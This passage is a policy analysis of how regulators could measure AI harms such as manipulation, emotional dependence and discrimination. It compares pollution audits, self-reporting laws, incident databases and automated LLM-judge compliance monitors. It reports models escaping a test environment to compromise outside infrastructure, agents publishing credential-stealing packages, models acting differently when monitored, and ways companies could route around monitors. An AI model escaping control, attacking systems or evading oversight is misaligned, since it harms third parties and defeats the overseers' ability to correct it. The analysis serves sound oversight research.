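Volkswagen automated this kind of gaming with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and switched on its diesel cars' full pollution controls only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratory's instruments measured the exhaust correctly, but repeating the test would have produced the same low readings. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by using portable instruments to measure the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

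An AI company could do something similar without altering any score, as Meta did when it cleaned up the results of ad searches that regulators ran. Continuous monitoring removes the schedule that local governments in Zou's study could exploit. It does less to solve the problem that Karplus and colleagues raise, because a company could route its most emotional conversations through a product that the monitor does not cover.

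### Auditors whom the factory does not choose

The Gujarat experiment kept human auditors and changed their incentives. Since 1996, this Indian state has required a yearly environmental audit from factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid an average of about 24,000 rupees. A full audit cost around 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors probably skipped some tests.

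Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative on 473 factories. They left 240 in the old system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
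- Engineers from independent institutions, mostly colleges, repeated a random 20% of the measurements, typically within about a week.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The repeat measurements, known as backchecks, also covered factories in the old system, so the researchers could see how much auditors had been hiding. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, shows that auditors under the old system reported 7% of factories as exceeding the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. They placed nearly three-quarters of factories just below the limit, where the backchecks found only 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit reports falsely showed a factory within the limit.

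The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Some bias remained, since readings still clustered just below the limit.

Factory emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for the worst polluters. The state made random assignment of auditors a general rule in 2015.

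The experiment tested the four changes together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. For example, the auditors' pay nearly doubled, which might have improved their work even if factories had still chosen them. Duflo and colleagues estimate that backchecks cost only about $180 per factory per year, but they could not reliably estimate the net benefit to society.

In a second experiment, the same team tested more frequent inspections by the regulator's own staff. Inspections and citations more than doubled, but costly penalties did not rise significantly. In a preliminary analysis, pollution fell by an estimated 0.10 standard deviations, a drop that could have been due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to show that inspections worked less well than the new audits, but the team suspects that factories responded weakly because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

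The effect of continuous monitors may also depend on consequences for polluters. In Surat, Gujarat, 344 factories already had monitors when the regulator randomly selected half of them for a market in pollution permits. According to J-PAL, the selected factories cut their emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the others.

### When central payment was not enough

Paying the auditor from a central fund removes one conflict of interest, but the auditor and the audited party can create another. Cities still operated the Chinese stations after they became automatic. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. So in 2016 the central government handed nearly all the stations to six private firms that it selected and paid.

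Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that cities then gave other work to the firms that ran their stations, such as supplying monitors for industrial zones. Among pairs of cities and firms that did business at some point, the probability of a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the firm that ran the city's stations than for the other five firms. The rate before the reform was 12.5%. The effect appeared only in cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

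After such a contract, the stations recorded cleaner air, but satellite measurements showed no improvement. Local authorities also penalised fewer nearby factories for air pollution. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that in cities with these contracts, collusion cancelled between 65% and 130% of the reform's benefit. The cities chose whether to sign contracts, and those that did were more polluted to begin with, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide. The finding is still a serious warning, because the central government had designed the system specifically to keep local officials away from the readings.

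### Which conditions hold for AI harms

The Gujarat reforms mostly concern who picks the auditor, who pays and who checks the work, so a regulator could apply them to AI companies with few changes. It could charge each company a fee, assign an auditor at random and have someone else repeat part of the audit. The Chinese contracts suggest adding a ban on other business between the auditor and the company. The ban might cover consulting work and early access to new models.

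Scale is a practical obstacle. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and more auditing capacity than the experiment needed. A country with five large chatbot companies and four qualified auditors would keep sending the same auditors back to the same companies, and each auditor could guess which companies it might want to please the next year.

The checks in Gujarat also needed a common standard of measurement. Auditors and backcheckers used the same technology and procedures, so it was difficult to blame a large disagreement on the method. But scorers can disagree widely about the same AI replies, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell found, so an AI auditor who wants a low figure can choose a lenient scorer and report its result honestly. A regulator could stop this by prescribing the scorer and its instructions. Backchecks would then expose a falsified score, although they could not show that the prescribed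 scorer was right.

Laboratories calibrate a gas analyser with a sample of known concentration. The nearest equivalent for AI may be an idea from economic theory that Duflo and colleagues discuss, in which a shop owner who doubts a cashier secretly puts an extra $20 in the till to see whether the cashier reports it. Duflo and colleagues considered this impractical for pollution because a regulator would have to encourage factories to pollute. It is easy with software, since a regulator could slip 100 manipulative conversations into the stream that a monitor scores and count how many it flags.

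Planting manipulative conversations would measure the monitor's sensitivity, but only to manipulation that people know how to write and agree is manipulation. Google DeepMind's judge was much less accurate on hard cases than on clear examples, and planted conversations would resemble the clear examples. A company that wanted to manipulate people without triggering flags would have a strong incentive to use manipulation that is hard to judge.

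Satellites are the hardest part of pollution monitoring to reproduce for AI harms. They measure the air without a city's permission, and the city cannot lower their readings by spraying water on a sensor. Some satellite products are built partly from ground readings, so they are not an independent check on those readings, and Fisman and colleagues avoided one for that reason. Nothing comparable measures manipulation or emotional dependence from outside. A second LLM judge reads the same transcripts as the first, usually with the company's permission, and may make the same mistakes.

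Discrimination is a partial exception. An outsider can send a hiring system pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In medicine, physical measurements such as blood pressure helped Obermeyer and colleagues show that patients with equal risk scores were not equally ill.

### People as the second instrument

The best reply to this objection is that people could take the satellite's place, either by judging a random sample of conversations or by answering questions about their own lives. The pollution studies support this reply because their satellites were useful without being very accurate. Zou's satellite measured particles in the whole column of air from the ground to space, only once a day at about 10:30 a.m., but there was no reason for its errors to change with EPA's schedule. A second instrument can therefore be crude and still expose gaming, as long as the company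 cannot influence it and its errors do not change with the company's incentives.

Human judgement partly meets this requirement. Suppose an auditor reports that 4% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative, and an independent panel reads a random 500 of the same replies and flags 50, or 10%. Chance cannot explain the difference, but the auditor can say that the panel was too strict, an objection that no factory in Gujarat could make to a laboratory result.

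One way round this may be to rank auditors against one another, as the Gujarat bonus scheme did. If most auditors report about half as many manipulative replies as the panel and one reports a tenth as many, that auditor needs to explain the difference, whatever the correct number is. The ranking would miss any bias that all the auditors share, and any manipulation that is invisible in a transcript, such as the hidden goals in the DeepMind experiments.

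Outcome surveys do not rely on transcripts. A regulator could ask random samples of chatbot users every few months about their sleep, spending and contact with friends, and see whether the answers improve when the company's flag rate falls. The questions would have to be about facts like these, since people who have been manipulated may not know it. A survey could also reveal harm to people who have stopped using the chatbot, which monitoring conversations cannot do.

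Such a survey works better for common harms than for rare ones. In a sample of 10,000 users, a problem that affects 2% would show up in about 200 people, and a fall to 100 would be obvious. A problem that affects 0.1% would show up in about ten, and a fall to five could easily be chance. OpenAI reported signs of psychosis and suicidal planning at rates close to 0.1%. For these harms, hospital or police records might be a better second instrument, if they noted chatbot use.

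Sleep and friendships also change for many reasons that have nothing to do with a chatbot. Karplus and colleagues had a similar problem with neighbouring sources of sulphur dioxide, so they studied isolated plants. Researchers could likewise study people who use only one chatbot, or introduce a safety change for a random half of users and survey both halves. The company would have to cooperate with the random split, but it should not choose whom to survey.

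## What self-reported compliance and incident reports have delivered

Most AI laws that touch on these harms rely on companies to report on themselves. The company usually decides whether an event meets the legal definition, does any measuring and writes the report. So far, companies have reported little when they could decide that a rule did not apply to them, but some reports have revealed problems that nobody had thought to measure.

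### What the laws require

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Serious incidents | August 2026, but see below |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | January 2026 |
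| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | January 2027 |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis referrals and safety protocols | July 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the European Union published in July 2026, does not name Article 73, the duty to report serious incidents, among the provisions it postpones. But it postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reporting duty will therefore probably have little practical effect before those dates. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one aim of the duty. The final guidance had still not appeared after the Omnibus became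 law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Discrimination by hiring software could qualify as a breach of fundamental rights. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would probably qualify only if it damaged the user's health, and ordinary conversation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

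The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but it is unclear whether Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a company to report an instance of it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the current text could already cover such cases and recommends that regulators clarify it.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly concern catastrophes. LawAI points out that three of SB 53's four kinds of reportable incident require physical harm to have already occurred, and one of those three requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is deception by a model that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and a developer can rarely judge that risk with confidence. Large developers also send California quarterly summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally,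 but they choose which assessments to carry out, so a developer that does fewer has less to report.

### Counting crisis referrals in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) comes closest to requiring a harm metric for chatbots. It applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not to bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, they must report each year how many referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. There are no reports to judge yet, and the first should cover 2026.

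An earlier version of the bill would have produced more informative numbers. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, and to submit to regular independent audits. The final law omits both counts and the audits. It requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it limits the annual report to a list of items that does not include the results of those measurements.

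A referral count on its own is hard to interpret. Suppose an operator has a million conversations a year, of which 600 contain explicit suicidal statements and 400 contain only vague ones. Its detector catches 90% of the explicit cases and 10% of the vague ones, and it wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other conversations. With one referral per flagged conversation, the operator reports 1,579 referrals, of which 999 are false alarms. With no change in users' distress, catching 60% of the vague cases would raise the count by 13%, while halving the false alarms instead would lower it by 32%.

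The law also gives operators a reason to issue too many notices. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, so a cautious operator might show a helpline number whenever a user sounds unhappy. That could help some people, but the published total would partly reflect legal caution.

Current detectors handle vague statements poorly. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which a user wondered about death without mentioning a method or time. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. Hanson knows of no validated method for predicting suicidal intent accurately at scale outside strict clinical settings, and the California law does not define "evidence-based". Nearly a dozen states have recently passed laws that require companion chatbots to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm, and most such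 laws also require reports on referrals.

The Office of Suicide Prevention would learn more if operators also reported their number of users and the share of cases the detector missed, as judged by clinicians reviewing a random sample. The law does not allow either figure in the report, so it would have to change first. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California's governor had signed further bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions.

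### When employers decide whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144 has a longer record. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

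A ratio of 0.8 just meets the 80% rule from US employment guidance. For tools that score people instead of selecting them, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. Nobody can tell from these figures how many employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that decides its recruiters have the final say can conclude it has nothing to publish, and people outside the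 company can't easily check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because a missing audit proves neither a violation nor compliance.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may really have been that even-handed, but employers with worse results could have stopped using the tool or decided the law did not cover it. The published ratios are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

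Even an accurate ratio can hide a problem at one employer, because the rules sometimes allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose two employers have the same number of applicants, half of them men and half women. At one, the tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, a ratio of 0.6. At the other, it selects 50% of each. The pooled ratio is 0.8, and both employers can publish it.

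City officials did little to find missing audits. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about automated hiring tools. Rejected applicants rarely know whether software played a part, so few are likely to complain.

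The law did produce some audits that would not otherwise have existed. An employer's failure to file a statement is not currently a clear violation, so a regulator could fix part of the problem by requiring every large employer to file one, even if it uses no covered tool. A false statement would then be a clear violation.

### Which incidents OpenAI reported

Uncertainty about a legal definition may also have affected incident reports under the EU AI Act. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and reported it to the EU's AI Office. But LawAI notes that OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not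 said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

This may be partly because "serious harm to property" in the EU definition seems to mean physical damage. The Commission's guidelines extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. It is also uncertain how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

Cyberattacks should be easier to report than manipulation, because they leave records on other people's computers and have victims with good reason to complain. LawAI proposes that California require reports of observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, so that developers do not have to judge how much the risk has increased. A similar rule for manipulation is difficult to write, because someone has to decide whether a reply was manipulative before there is an event to report.

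### Fast data from the platforms themselves

A regulator might hope to avoid late or selective reports by collecting records automatically. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for content moderation. Since September 2023, it has required very large platforms to submit a record of each decision to remove or restrict a user's content, which goes into a database run by the European Commission. Each record includes the reason for the decision and whether the platform used automation. Large platforms submit millions of records in a standard format, often soon after the decision.

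In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the companies' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. The researchers partly blame the database, whose categories did not always suit the decisions that platforms had to record.

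*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) analyzed 131 million records from November 2023 and reached a similar conclusion. It found some gains in transparency, but the database's structure left platforms a lot of discretion over what to disclose. For example, a platform may be able to describe the same removal as illegal content or as a breach of its own terms, which changes the totals for both.

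The records arrive quickly, but they are not independent because each platform fills in its own. China's automatic stations, by contrast, sent readings directly from an instrument. Outsiders cannot check most of the platforms' records because the database does not include the posts. Posts that a platform failed to moderate generate no record, so the database has the same gap as Facebook's proactive rate.

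In *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025), Shahi, Tessa and colleagues examined 1.58 billion records from the eight months around the 2024 European Parliament elections and found no significant change in moderation. The platforms may have done nothing special for the elections, or the database may not show what they did. Researchers cannot tell which from the records alone.

The database is still an improvement on annual summaries. Researchers could find the inconsistencies only because the platforms had to submit detailed records in a common format. An AI company's classifier flags would allow similar checks, but a regulator would also have to read a sample of the conversations to know whether the flags were right.

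### Adverse event reports from medicine and transport

Reports of individual incidents have a longer history in medicine and transport. An adverse event reporting system collects reports of harm after a product is in use, from companies that must report or people who choose to. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes one for AI. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Users and businesses could voluntarily report less severe harms.

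Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list of reportable events because vague or broad rules can bury a regulator in reports of little value. They also argue that a duty to report actual events gives companies less discretion than a periodic assessment of their own risks. But a narrow list would leave most cases of emotional dependence or everyday manipulation to voluntary reporting. They acknowledge that their focus on severe events does not make existing harms such as bias less important.

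In medicine, voluntary reports can miss most of the harm. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. The median was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions. If 6% of cases are reported and a publicity campaign raises this to 12%, the number of reports doubles while the harm stays the same.

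A legal duty to report harm helps only if companies follow it. US carmakers must report claims of deaths and injuries involving their vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In 2015, the agency announced $70 million in penalties against Honda for failing to report 1,729 such claims over 11 years and for other lapses. Honda attributed the missing claims partly to computer errors and partly to reading the reporting rule too narrowly.

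To reduce under-reporting in aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers, who can receive protection from penalties such as licence suspension if they report. Gailmard and colleagues suggest similar protection for AI companies that report promptly and have not been wilfully negligent. This makes sense for near misses, which a company could otherwise keep secret at little risk. But while a pilot usually knows when two planes came too close, neither a company nor its user may know that a chatbot has made the user dependent.

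Gailmard and colleagues also warn that reports are of little use for estimating the size of a risk without base rates, such as how many people use a model and for what. If one chatbot has ten times as many users as another, fifty reports about the first and five about the second could reflect the same risk. Even this comparison assumes that both groups of users are equally likely to report problems.

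### Severity scores for public incidents

Public databases accept reports from anyone, so they don't rely on the company. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to rate each case in the AI Incident Database from negligible to catastrophic for every type of harm. The types come from a Georgetown University taxonomy, to which MIT added psychological harm and epistemic harm (harm to people's beliefs and knowledge). According to MIT, the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other.

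A model can score incident reports fairly consistently, but its scores can reflect only what the reports describe. If a newspaper covers a teenager's breakdown in detail, the model has plenty to assess, but a similar case that the family keeps private never enters the database. Many submissions draw on news coverage, so the counts probably follow publicity as well as harm. A series of lawsuits could cause a surge in reported psychological harm even if chatbots were becoming safer.

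The tracker also leaves out diffuse harms. For example, someone may become isolated after many pleasant evenings with a chatbot, although no single evening would count as an incident. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) adds that incident databases cover tangible harms from deployed systems and omit near misses.

The categories can also overlap, since one incident may cause both financial and psychological harm, so adding them up would count some incidents twice. MIT describes trends in the data as indicative and recommends further analysis to confirm them.

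### Harms that nobody had thought to measure

The best argument for self-reporting is that people can report something unexpected, while a metric can count only what has already been defined. Gailmard and colleagues point out that US drug and device reporting systems let regulators watch for risks without specifying them in advance. They also describe RADAR, a project in which academic researchers investigated individual cases and found reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine reports had missed.

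Some of OpenAI's testers thought the sycophantic version of GPT-4o seemed slightly off before any metric showed a problem. AI companies, including OpenAI, also provided the most informative rates of distress among chatbot users, since nobody else had the conversations.

Kolt and colleagues argue that developers should report near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities, including manipulation, to governments. Developers may see these long before anyone is hurt. To encourage reporting, they propose that companies receive safety information from others only if they contribute their own.

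Reports are most useful when someone can follow them up with measurement. In 1999, US health officials suspended a new rotavirus vaccine after 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants. The reports could not show how often the vaccine caused the obstruction, but later studies of vaccinated and unvaccinated infants put the risk at roughly one extra case in 10,000. Researchers could do those studies because medical records showed who had received the vaccine and who had become ill. For chatbots, the company holds the usage records, and often nobody has recorded the harm.

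## Automated compliance monitoring for AI: designs, trials and limits

A company that reports on itself can decide not to count an event. Software that scored a random sample of conversations and sent the results directly to a regulator would remove much of that discretion. Researchers have proposed continuous monitors for AI systems, and one of them has published a working version with a small test of its accuracy.

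### From a conversation to a disclosure

Consider a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day, and a regulator who wants to know how many of them are manipulative. A monitor could work like this:

1. The service logs each conversation with the time, the model version and the instructions the model received.
2. Software draws a random 1% of the day's conversations, which is 100,000.
3. An LLM judge labels each one as manipulative or not.
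4. Software divides the number of flags by 100,000 to get a daily rate.
5. It compares the rate with a threshold that ordinary variation rarely crosses.
6. If the rate crosses the threshold, a person receives an alert, reads some of the flagged conversations and looks for the cause.
7. The regulator receives the rate, the alert and the reviewer's findings.

Each step involves a choice that can change the result. For example, if the log omits the model's instructions, a reviewer cannot see that the model had a hidden goal, as it did in Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments.

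The alert is also ambiguous. At the earlier example's prevalence of 0.1%, sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 99.5%, the judge flags about 590 conversations in the sample on an ordinary day, with a standard deviation of about 24. A threshold three standard deviations above that is 663. If manipulation doubled, the expected count would be 679, and the alert would have about a three in four chance of going off on the first day. But if a change in the model's writing style lowered specificity to 99.4%, the expected count would rise to 689 with no change in manipulation.

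The software shows when to look, but a person who can recognise manipulation has to read flagged conversations to tell the two cases apart. In a sample of 200, about 53 would be manipulative if manipulation had doubled, and about 26 if only the writing style had changed.

### A working monitor and its test

Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, describes an open-source monitor called govllm. Dussert uses the term "compliance fiction" for the assumption that a system that passed an assessment at launch still complies later. The operator of govllm chooses criteria based on legal duties, such as transparency and data protection, and gives each one a weight. An LLM judge j then scores a reply u from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and the overall score is

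S(j, u) = w₁s₁(j, u) + w₂s₂(j, u) + … + wₙsₙ(j, u)

where the weights w add up to 1. A weighted sum can conceal a serious failure. If a reply scores 1 on data protection (weight 0.5), 1 on transparency (0.3) and 0.4 on non-manipulation (0.2), its total is 0.88. Dussert therefore adds a minimum score for each criterion, and govllm stops using a model that falls below any of them, whatever its total. The operator sets the weights and the minimums, so a company could set lenient ones.

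A new model first answers a set of test prompts, and a person must approve it before it serves users. If its scores later fall below a threshold, govllm suspends it.

To test the judges, Dussert assembled 49 prompt-reply pairs covering five criteria. Each criterion has four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply on a health or legal matter encourages the user to consult a professional. The expected answers draw on guidance from bodies such as the French data protection authority, but outside experts have not yet validated them. Four small open models answered the questions in three different orders. On a separate set of prompts, Dussert also checked whether each judge's written explanations supported its scores.

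| Judge | Answers that matched the expected ones | Explanations that supported the score |
|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 69.1% | 91.6% |
| gemma3:4b | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| qwen3:1.7b | 60.2% | 92.6% |
| mistral:7b | 51.5% | 92.7% |

Random guessing would match about half of the expected answers, and mistral:7b did barely better, even though its explanations were the most consistent. No judge reached the 70% that Dussert had set as the standard for reliability. Reordering the questions could change accuracy a great deal, and in one case it cut phi4-mini's accuracy on data protection from 77.5% to 52.5%.

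Dussert's solution is to give each criterion to the judge that does best on it. This panel matched 72.6% of the expected answers, 3.5 points more than phi4-mini alone. But Dussert chose and scored the panel on the same examples, which inflates its result, and nearly all of the gain comes from the ten transparency examples, where qwen3:1.7b replaces phi4-mini. Averaging all four judges gave only 61.8%.

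Larger models might do much better. Dussert used small ones so that the monitor could run on a laptop without sending private conversations to another company. Each criterion had about ten examples, so the margin of error for each is close to 30 percentage points, which is too wide to tell which judge is best on each criterion.

### When agreement among judges is evidence

Dussert also proposes using disagreement among judges to decide which replies a person should read. For each reply, govllm can calculate the variance of the judges' overall scores:

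variance(u) = average of (S(j, u) − mean score for u)² over all the judges

If the variance exceeds a limit, the reply goes to a person. Dussert argues that such disagreement may reveal a legal grey area that should not be resolved automatically.

The test results suggest that some of the disagreement between the two judges came from a basic mistake by one of them, not from unclear law. On questions about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a text the model reads, phi4-mini matched 81.5% of the expected answers and qwen3:1.7b only 37.1%, so the two must often have disagreed. Dussert attributes the low figure to judges that confuse a description of an attack with obedience to it.

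Agreement among judges is evidence of compliance only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose that 50 replies in 1,000 break a rule and that each of four judges misses 30% of the violations. If their errors are independent, all four will miss a given violation less than 1% of the time, so unanimous approval is strong evidence of compliance. If they all miss the same violations, 15 will pass unanimously, with no disagreement to prompt a review. An operator can find out which case applies only by having people read a random sample of the replies that every judge approved.

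In govllm's ordinary operation, a single judge scores each criterion, so there may be no disagreement to detect. All the judges score the same reply only in a separate comparison mode.

The program can also send users to whichever model has the best scores, which turns the score into a target. One of its options rewards improvement as well as the current score S:

priority = αS + (1 − α) × (change in S)

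With α = 0.5, a model that stays at 0.90 gets a priority of 0.45. A model that has risen from 0.60 to 0.80 gets 0.50, so it receives the users even though its score is lower. Dussert has not yet tested this option, or the detection of falling scores, on data from a live service.

### Should compliance itself be automatic?

In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that AI companies will eventually have no realistic alternative to automated compliance. An AI product may combine dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and its developers may change it constantly, so it may be different by the time human experts finish assessing it. Manual compliance is also expensive. They cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and could cost as much as €400,000 for some types.

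The proposed algorithm has two parts. The Inspector uses information about an AI system to determine whether the system complies with a law. If the system does not comply, the Inspector identifies the specific problem, such as a training dataset and the provision it violates. The Mechanic then tries to fix the problem, perhaps by correcting the dataset or retraining the model, and runs the Inspector again. The loop ends when the Inspector finds no violation.

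The Inspector needs information that is complete, current and verifiable. Marino and Lane are most concerned about a wrong finding of compliance, because the Mechanic would then leave the violation in place. A single missing fact could cause such an error. Some of the facts come from suppliers there is no reason to trust, and verifying their data without direct access is still an open problem.

The proposal is a blueprint that also specifies a benchmark dataset for testing future algorithms. It is most convincing for duties about records and components, such as keeping logs. For manipulation, the loop would optimise the chatbot to pass the Inspector. Suppose the Inspector wrongly passes a manipulative chatbot 10% of the time, and each repair changes the chatbot's style without making it less manipulative. If the Inspector's errors are independent between rounds, about 65% of such chatbots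 will pass within ten rounds. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping a second Inspector that the Mechanic cannot run.

The argument from scale is also limited because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size. Reading 11,000 conversations is about as informative for a service with a billion conversations as for one with 10 million. People can therefore estimate how common a harm is without reading everything, but they cannot react within seconds, which matters if an AI agent is about to transfer money to a thief.

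### The European duty to monitor after launch

Article 72 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes this as metric reporting, but Article 72 does not prescribe a particular metric. A provider could use an LLM judge, customer complaints, occasional manual checks or a mixture.

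Dussert relies on a related provision, Article 9, which calls risk management a "continuous iterative process". A single assessment at launch would not satisfy it, but regular reviews might, even without software that scores every reply.

Article 72 does not solve the problem of biased reports, because the provider does the monitoring itself. It would also do more about discrimination by hiring software than about emotional dependence, since the Act does not treat ordinary chatbot conversation as high-risk. The high-risk rules have been postponed until at least December 2027, so there is no record yet of what providers measure.

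### Energy and water, where a meter exists

Live monitoring is easier to defend when an instrument can sense the relevant quantity. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, proposes that data centres enforce environmental limits as they operate. Software would check each computing job before it starts and block any that would push water use above the site's permit. It would also move flexible work away from a site whose electricity had become too carbon-intensive. Under conventional reporting, an operator compares a quarter's carbon emissions with a target and adjusts its plans for the next quarter, after the emissions have already happened.

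The readings arrive about every five minutes for grid carbon intensity, hourly for energy, and daily to seasonally for water permits. Cruzes argues that each limit should apply over the same period as the physical process it governs, because a site could use too much water in the dry season and still have an acceptable annual average.

This is also a design and not a trial. Its logic is sound for water but not for manipulation, because blocking a job that would use too much water prevents that use, while blocking a reply that a judge flags as manipulative prevents only the kinds of manipulation the judge detects. The point about timing still applies, though. A monitor may need to stop a fraudulent payment within seconds, while emotional dependence may develop over a year, and a daily flag rate is poorly suited to detecting it.

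Even a metered quantity can be hard for outsiders to obtain. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group launched a tool that estimates the energy use of closed AI models, whose token counts and prices are much easier to track than their electricity use. California is making large companies, including AI firms, report their carbon emissions, but Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) reports that a recent appeals court ruling could make it harder to track AI's full footprint.

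### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the broadest account of the practical obstacles. It draws on three workshops that NIST's AI centre held in April and May 2025. Participants included about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The team also reviewed 87 papers and sorted its findings into six kinds of monitoring.

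| Kind of monitoring | Question | One difficulty that participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct labels for real cases arrive late or never |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality for people? | Operators know little about who the users are |
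| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Rules differ between places and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Metrics for benefits to people are still undeveloped |

Manipulation and dependence fall mainly under human factors, which made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that this area may be relatively underexplored. Participants asked how to monitor flattery and other manipulative design, and pointed out that the stakes change if the users are children. Asking users directly is also difficult, since people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

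Participants complained about the lack of high-quality ground truth, meaning labels reliable enough to check a system against. Without such labels, a monitor can detect that a chatbot's replies have changed but not whether they have become worse. Several participants mentioned cost, and one view was that either monitoring has to become cheap enough to be practical or companies have to become willing to pay more. Another participant said that approval could take months even for human-subjects studies that were exempt from full ethical review.

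Researchers have asked how an incident report could capture a harm spread across thousands of people and perhaps invisible in any one of them. NIST's definition of monitoring leaves out part of this problem, because it covers an AI system and the components that interact with it but not indicators for society as a whole.

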